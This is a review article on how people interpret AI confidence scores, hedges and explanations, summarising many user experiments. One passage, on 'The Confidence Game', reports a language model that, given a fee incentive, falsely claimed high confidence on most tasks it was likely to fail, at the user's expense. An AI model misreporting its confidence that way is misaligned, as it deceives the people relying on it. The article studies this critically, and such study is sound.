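A calibrated confidence score gives the chance that an answer is right, and people who read it another way act differently. Someone who thinks a score of 85% means that 85% of the answer is accurate may look for an error in an answer that has none, while someone who thinks it means the AI has already checked the answer won't look at all. Most of the interviewees still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, though some found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had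 calculated them.

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Knowing when a chatbot was unsure mattered to 79% of them for health advice and to 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or read the chatbot's sources. The survey covered only requests for a rating, so it doesn't show whether people would ignore one displayed on the screen.

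### Six ways to present the same answer

The following month, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The screenshot had one of six displays:

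- no indicator
- a label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources plus matching language, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

Participants rated the chatbot on several five-point scales. The table lists the significant differences between displays, with effect sizes in standard deviations:

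| Rating | Higher | Lower | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Label | Percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust | Sources | Percentage | 0.16 |
| Overall impression | Label | Bubble | 0.13 |
| Overall impression | Sources | Bubble | 0.20 |
| Overall impression | Sources | Percentage | 0.18 |
| Enough information to judge accuracy | Sources plus language | Bubble | 0.14 |

These effects are small. Even with the largest effect, 0.20, a random person from the group with the higher average would give the higher rating only about 56% of the time. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.79 with sources and 3.66 with percentages or bubbles, but no two displays differed significantly on this measure.

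The table does not show that percentages are the worst format, because some people in that group saw "30%", which should lower their trust, while the source icons never indicated any doubt. A useful display would raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. None of these displays could do that, because the experiment assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

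On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. If they had read 85% and 30% as chances of being right, the gap should have been much wider, at least for percentages. But the effect of the confidence level did not differ significantly between formats. Its effect on perceived accuracy also did not differ significantly between topics, although Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators worked less well for medical questions.

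Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust or overall impression. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The display should still have mattered, even though participants no longer needed it to judge that answer, because the question was about trust in the chatbot's responses in general. A chatbot that expresses low confidence in a wrong answer deserves more trust than one that expresses high confidence.

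People made a little allowance for a chatbot's stated confidence when it was wrong. Errors made with high confidence reduced trust more than errors made with low confidence, although this may be partly because trust had started higher in the high-confidence case. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots should err on the side of caution when they state confidence.

Nobody in this experiment had to act on an answer, which may have made the indicators easier to ignore. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, also found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

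### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can't learn from a single screenshot how reliable a chatbot's confidence is. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers gave 200 people 50 trials each. In every trial, the participant watched moving dots for one second, and an AI then named a colour as having the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help participants judge the answer. The AI was right half the time.

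Each participant had one of four AIs. The table gives a typical score for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and end:

| AI | Score when right | Score when wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

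With the overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early trials but only 19% in the late ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula based on log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and are zero at 50%. If the AI reports a confidence of *c*, the person perceives a chance *v* that it is right:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

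Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. Someone who trusts every score exactly as stated has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The participants' initial averages were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69.

A reported confidence of 50% has log odds of zero, so the right-hand side is 0.60. The odds are then *e* to the power of 0.60, or 1.82, and the probability is 1.82 / 2.82, or about 65%. People therefore initially read "50%" as about 65%.

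After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how surprised the person is. Suppose the AI reports 50% and turns out to be wrong. The person expected a 65% chance of a right answer, so the surprise is −0.65. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust moved by an average of 0.46 times the surprise after an error, so *b* would fall by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30. The next "50%" would read as about 58%. After 50 trials with this AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8, which changes the readings considerably:

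| Score on screen | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people still judged the AI correctly in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The average sensitivity of these people ended at 0.01, so on the whole they had stopped using the score rather than continuing to trust high scores. Those who learned reached −2.15, which means they trusted the AI more when its score was low. Reversed scores can occur in practice. GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.41 when Duan and colleagues converted them to numbers using the values people usually assign to them.

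Real systems would also be harder to learn because their scores are less informative. Someone who used this experiment's scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. Even with the standard AI, an answer with a score of 70% was almost always right. In Kumaran's tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.70. With such scores, users would learn very little from each outcome, and 50 trials might not be enough.

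### Without feedback

Li and Steyvers note that learning would be harder if people found out the truth late or never. This is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot about history or medicine. In Li and Steyvers' formula, people learn only by finding out the truth, so without it they would go on reading "50%" as 65%.

Partial feedback can mislead too. Suppose a user checks every answer with a score below 90% and accepts the rest. If only 70% of the answers she accepts are right, her checks won't reveal it. She would also have to check some of the answers she normally accepts because of their high scores.

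In an experiment without feedback, few people noticed that an AI's confidence scores were too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and its score. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 29% of those in the 60% group recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the scores were about right.

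In a second experiment, another 126 people received help during practice. They read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback after every photograph. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback:

| Average score | Help in practice | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy from AI |
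|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

For the overconfident AI, the help reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. People lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. They could have kept using the AI and subtracted ten points from its scores. The warning may have encouraged this loss of trust, because its example was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. People also had only ten practice photographs. Li and Steyvers' participants judged their overconfident AI correctly only 55% of the time in their first ten trials.

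Li and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to calibrate the scores. In their experiments, people benefited most from a calibrated AI, with or without the extra help.

People may misuse even a calibrated score if they misjudge themselves. Suppose someone is 90% sure of her own answer but is right only 60% of the time when she feels this sure. If an AI gives a different answer with 75% confidence, she will reject it, although she should follow it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried three ways to calibrate people's self-confidence: having them consider the opposite answer, having them think of their answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both worked, though people found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less. In a later experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's self-confidence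 reduced underreliance and improved their results but did not reduce overreliance.

### Does calibration change what people do?

Two experiments in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested whether people follow calibrated scores more closely than uncalibrated ones. In one, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as bank officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. After each case, participants saw the real outcome, except for a comparison group, which saw random outcomes.

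Calibration cut the scores' expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly changed people's behaviour. The correlation between the scores and people's ratings rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that an average error of ten points clearly affected people. The results may differ because this study used correlation, which shows whether people act more decisively on higher scores than on lower ones but ignores the overall level. If calibration lowered every rain forecast by ten points and people cancelled fewer picnics as a result, the correlation could stay the same. The study therefore shows that calibration didn't make people follow differences between scores more closely, but it may still have affected what they did.

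What did raise the correlation was a further adjustment based on prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the probability that people perceive is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The experiments used γ = 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans. At this value, a stated 90% feels like 79%, and a stated 10% like 17%. The adjustment reverses the formula, so the screen shows a calibrated chance of 79% as roughly 90%.

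Calibrated scores with this adjustment had the highest correlation with people's ratings in both experiments. The difference was significant in every comparison except the one with adjusted but uncalibrated scores in the loan experiment. But the adjustment also spreads the scores further apart, which can raise the correlation even if people pay no more attention to them. People who follow the scores more closely also don't necessarily make better decisions. People's stated trust did not differ significantly among the versions with real outcomes, so asking users whether they trust a system may not reveal how they act on it.

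### Whole answers, reasoning steps or single words

All these displays give one statement for the whole answer, although a long answer can be sound in one place and doubtful in another. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with yes-or-no answers. Each person saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could click on the AI's links or search the web before deciding. There were four groups of 48:

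- No certainty statement.
- One score for the whole answer, shown as a bar.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- Red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
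| Reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Because the AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the benefit of agreeing with more right answers and the harm of agreeing with more wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

Perhaps participants trusted the words that weren't highlighted. The highlighting was based on token probabilities, which measure uncertainty about wording as well as fact, so a false claim in predictable words may not be highlighted in red. Some participants said the colours showed them where to check, while others found the colours distracting.

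People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less often. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a certainty statement, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram replaced outside checks because it seemed to let people assess the answer without leaving the page. But the diagram's scores came from the same model as the answer, so both could be wrong in the same ways.

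The experiment can't show that detail alone caused these effects. The scores for words came from token probabilities, while the others came from stated confidence, and each had its own design. The diagram also added arguments, so it was partly an explanation. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted these differences because real systems have them too. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and did not correct its scores for overconfidence. Better scores might have helped people more, though the questions were so hard that even people who checked carefully often got them wrong.

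### Scores that mislead on purpose

If people don't respond to accurate scores as they should, a designer could show them inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people to identify art periods and cities from images, detect sarcasm in online posts and predict incomes. Participants first marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw advice on the same scale and could adjust their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

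Participants changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a program that predicts how a person will react to advice. They then searched for the adjustment to the confidence scores that would make people's final answers most accurate. The adjustment multiplies the log odds of the recommended answer by α and adds β. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 60% becomes 80%, and no score is below 73%. The best adjustment made the advice look considerably more confident than it was.

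In a new experiment, people who saw the exaggerated scores improved more on nearly all of the four tasks than people who saw the original scores. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for art and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain in accuracy was significant when the British and American results were combined (p = .009).

Exaggerated confidence helped because the advice was much more accurate than the people. The advice was right 90% of the time on art and 87% on cities, while people working alone were right 64% and 71% of the time. With a gap that wide, almost anything that makes people follow the advice will help, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out about earlier experiments. In the study by Li and colleagues, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one.

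The benefit might not last either. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they never saw a confident answer turn out to be wrong. Li and Steyvers' participants, who did get feedback, learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident AI. A designer who wanted to keep influencing such users would have to exaggerate the AI's confidence more and more.

The main objection to altering the displayed confidence is that it deceives people. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use, though they also describe it as a nudge that could help people understand what a number means. The adjustment based on prospect theory has a similar defence. If "90%" feels like 79%, then showing 90% when the true chance is 79% gives people the right impression.

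That defence fails for anyone who bases decisions on the exact score, and the users who reason about it most carefully lose the most. Suppose checking an answer costs 15 and accepting a wrong one costs 100, so the user should check anything below 85%. If the screen shows 90% for an answer that has a 79% chance of being right, she will accept it at an expected cost of 21 instead of checking it for 15.

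Designers can also adapt scores to the people using them while keeping the scores calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez adjusted the scores in their card game so that they were calibrated separately for cases where participants felt more or less sure of their own judgement, a property called multicalibration. This improved the participants' results.

Deliberate distortion is more worrying when the company behind the AI profits from being trusted. Li and colleagues warn that adjusted scores could steer people into choices that harm them. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *The Confidence Game*. In their model, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it, and the agent collects the fee even if it fails. Suppose success is worth 100, doing the task herself costs 40 and the fee is 10. Doing it herself leaves her with 60. Delegating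 leaves her with 100*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate only if *p* is at least 70%.

If the user believes the agent is honest, the agent can earn the fee on a task it will probably fail by claiming high confidence. When it fails, the user will blame bad luck, because even an honest agent sometimes fails at tasks it is confident about. Honest reporting therefore cannot be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The agent's only reason not to exaggerate is that it may lose future work if it fails repeatedly.

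Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. By their calculation, this misreporting lost the user 68% of what she could have gained from delegating. A user who understood the agent's strategy could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed to choose well. The experiment gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so it doesn't show that commercial chatbots do this.

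## Do reasons improve judgement or only raise trust?

Suppose a program labels a book review "positive" with 63% confidence. "It praises the characters" is a reason for the answer, while "It praises the characters but calls the ending dull" is a reason for the confidence, because it also explains why the score isn't higher. The arguments for adding reasons to a score are mostly about reasons for the confidence, but nearly all experiments have tested reasons for the answer.

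Like exaggerated scores, reasons can raise people's accuracy just by making them follow an accurate AI more often. Suppose an AI labels 50 reviews and gets 42 right, and reasons make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any label. On average, they will accept 2.1 more right labels and 0.4 more wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by 3.4 percentage points, even though they are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

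### Explanations added to a score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large test, with 1,626 participants. Many earlier studies had a wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which both were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

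Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a calibrated confidence score. The remaining groups saw the same answer and score, plus a reason for the answer. For reviews, the display highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked. For logic questions, it gave a justification of at most two sentences, adapted from a test preparation book or written by the researchers. Each group had about 100 people.

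The score helped, but adding an explanation brought no significant further improvement in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and score, and 88% when highlighting was added. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. The bar charts in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues had similarly not helped.

This lack of change hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

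Bansal and colleagues also tried an "adaptive" explanation. When the AI's confidence was below about 89%, the display also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite label. This comes closer to giving a reason for the confidence, but the display did not say whether the highlighted evidence, such as a complaint near the end of a review, may have lowered it.

The cut-off was well placed, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 with lower confidence. People who saw both sides agreed with the AI less often on those 25, as intended, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was still right about 18 of the 25, so doubting it helped only people who could work out which seven were wrong.

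People still liked some of these explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with phrases picked by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence score.

### Longer explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked but show no confidence score, so readers have to guess from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

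In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table compares the AUROC of the models' internal confidence, which readers never saw, with that of the readers' estimates:

| Model | Internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers also greatly overestimated how often the answers to the multiple-choice questions were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not do detectably better.

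The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the level of certainty and the answer, as in "I am not sure that the answer is A."

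Readers trusted confident wording more. They trusted short explanations more than bare hedges, and long explanations more than short ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare hedges, a difference that could be due to chance.

In this experiment, each question appeared with all three hedges, so the hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence. Someone who read only "I am sure that the answer is A" had to judge the answer from their own knowledge. Adding an explanation of up to a hundred words did not improve readers' judgement.

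The long texts mostly gave reasons for the answer, though some of the unsure ones also gave reasons for doubt. The reasons for doubt could be poor, because the prompt told the model to be unsure regardless of its actual confidence. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but in the unsure version it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

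### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then used the same data to simulate a chatbot whose hedges match its internal confidence. They used two cut-offs to divide the answers into low, medium and high confidence, and kept only the estimates from readers who had happened to see the matching hedge. For a low-confidence answer, for example, they kept the estimates of people who had read "I am not sure".

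For all three models, matched hedges made readers' estimates better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the default explanations did. Readers benefited without needing to know why the model was unsure.

Participants' own answers did not improve, however. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who doubted the model rarely knew a better answer, and the experiment did not test whether hedges help people who can look up the answer.

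### Confident wording and missed errors

A chatbot's reasoning can contain mistakes that a careful reader would notice, and confident wording may make readers less careful. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each saw one picture with a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasons.

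Park and colleagues started with sound reasoning and put errors into some of it. They also gave each text one of three tones: hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the AI from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
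|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants reported an error 50% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. These rates seem to cover texts with sound reasoning as well as flawed ones, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed texts. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as leading people to miss real errors.

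The tone made almost no difference to agreement or trust, whereas it strongly affected what readers believed in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because people have their own views on moral questions. The hedges were also spread through the reasoning, while theirs applied directly to the answer.

Flawed reasoning lowered people's trust only if they noticed the flaw. Those who reported the error gave the AI an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest error to notice. They were also the most common error in an automatic check of reasoning from six models, affecting 56% to 68% of the texts. People probably miss even more errors in ordinary use, because nobody asks them to look for them.

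### Explanations that only raise confidence

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a reason for it, either in writing or as a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their own answer each time.

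| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Since the explanation always came last, some of the rise in confidence could have come from spending more time on the puzzle.

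In the second experiment, 100 new students attempted ten such puzzles, and the AI was right on six. Students working alone were right 25% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer were right 54% to 61% of the time, whether that answer came alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or the probabilities of all the options. They could have scored 60% by always following the AI.

Students who saw the probabilities correctly solved 38% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 16% for those who read explanations. This difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people.

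An explanation might raise confidence just by being there. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of human readers. The models judged the accuracy of a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the data behind the forecast. In some cases they also read an explanation of how that data had led to the forecast, and in others they read a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different week.

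| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Each explanation raised confidence slightly, though the placebo's effect was only borderline significant (p = .051). In a similar experiment, adding an explanation to the same data did not raise confidence significantly.

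The larger effect came from altered data. Lukassen and colleagues changed the figures for earlier weeks so that winter use looked too low and summer use too high, which made the forecasts unreliable. The models identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations described how the altered figures led to the forecast without mentioning any problem with the figures. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation.

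None of this shows how people would react. It is more relevant to companies that use one language model to check the work of another.

### Reasons for the confidence itself

Few studies have compared reasons for an AI's confidence with reasons for its answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did so with 208 people, who each considered eight factual claims. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

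One group read why the AI was certain or unsure, in texts produced with CLUE, the fact-checking method by Sun and colleagues. Another read why the AI had reached its verdict. The third saw only the verdict and the score, repeated as a sentence. The table shows how often each group used the AI's verdict:

| AI's verdict | Reasons for the certainty | Reasons for the verdict | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
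| Right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| High certainty | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Low certainty | 46% | 50% | 44% |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, with no significant differences between the groups. Reasons for the certainty also did not help people follow the score. The gap between high and low certainty was 12 points for people who read the reasons and 21 for people who saw only the score, though this difference could also be due to chance.

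The explanations did not raise trust either. According to Sun, people's average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78 out of 7 with reasons for the certainty, 5.70 with reasons for the verdict and 5.78 with neither.

Access to the documents probably explains much of this. Among people who saw only the score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. The explanations replaced some of this reading, and all three groups decided about equally well. Explanations might matter more when people have nothing else to read.

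The reasons for the certainty were also hard to follow. In one example, the AI labelled a claim false with 31% certainty. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to the explanation, one phrase in a document raised the AI's certainty by contradicting the claim, and part of the same phrase lowered it by agreeing with the claim. The 31% was also easy to misread as a probability, which would mean that the verdict was more likely wrong than right. It was calculated from entropy, whereas the probability a model gives its choice between two verdicts is normally at least 50%.

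Sun and colleagues found that CLUE's explanations were only weakly connected to the model's real uncertainty. Warren and colleagues made small edits to improve the explanations, but their experiment shows only that these texts didn't help. Clearer and more faithful reasons still might. Counterfactual explanations of confidence have helped people predict a model's score, but they have yet to pass a test of this kind.

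### Reasons that users can check

Explanations clearly improved judgement in the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 answered six of them correctly. One group saw only its answers. The others also saw its probabilities for all the options, its written reasons, or the short justifications from the study by Bansal and colleagues.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
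|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Short justifications | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's reasons were more accurate than any other group and more accurate than the AI. Their accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than that of people who saw only the answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers, and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. If the reasons had only raised trust, people would have accepted more wrong answers as well.

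Cohen and colleagues think the format may explain why written reasons helped here but not with the visual puzzles. An LSAT question is a short written argument, so readers can compare each step of a written explanation with the question's text. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to turn the words back into shapes and positions.

The experiment does not show that reasons are better than a good score, because ChatGPT-5's probabilities were of little use: it often gave very high ones to its wrong answers. The groups again had only 20 students each. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one set may be a copying mistake.

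Experts also benefit from reasons they can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players answered questions, saw two AI programs' answers with confidence scores and reasons, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron (number 5) and fluorine (number 9) in the periodic table, which is nitrogen (number 7). One program answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. The other used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The team kept its original answer, nitrogen.

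Players rarely mentioned scores when they discussed changing an answer. When they followed the scores, they were right only 52% of the time. The scores came from programs built by different people, so 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. The explanation also affected how much a score influenced a team's choice. When an explanation referred to specific clues in the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

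Because this was not a controlled experiment, the programs that cited clues may have been better, or the questions easier. Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, though these features are weak signs of quality. The best predictors of a right answer were that the program had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Only grounding in evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both players' choices and right answers.

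### Sources and visible weaknesses

Reasons can also help by exposing a weakness. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. Some of its answers came with an explanation that gave reasons for the answer, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

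Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers whether they were right or wrong. Sources made them rely somewhat more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on wrong answers with no explanation. This result comes from only three explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

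Sources may influence people partly just by being shown. Warren and colleagues note that people in this experiment clicked on a link only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of people read both documents for every claim. Some participants used the explanations to test the AI, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

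Making an AI's output easier to check does not always help people judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface meant to help people navigate the large amount of information an AI agent produces and judge whether its result is correct. Users found errors faster with the interface, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Their confidence in their judgements rose by about half a standard deviation on average, and by 0.85 standard deviations when they accepted a wrong result.
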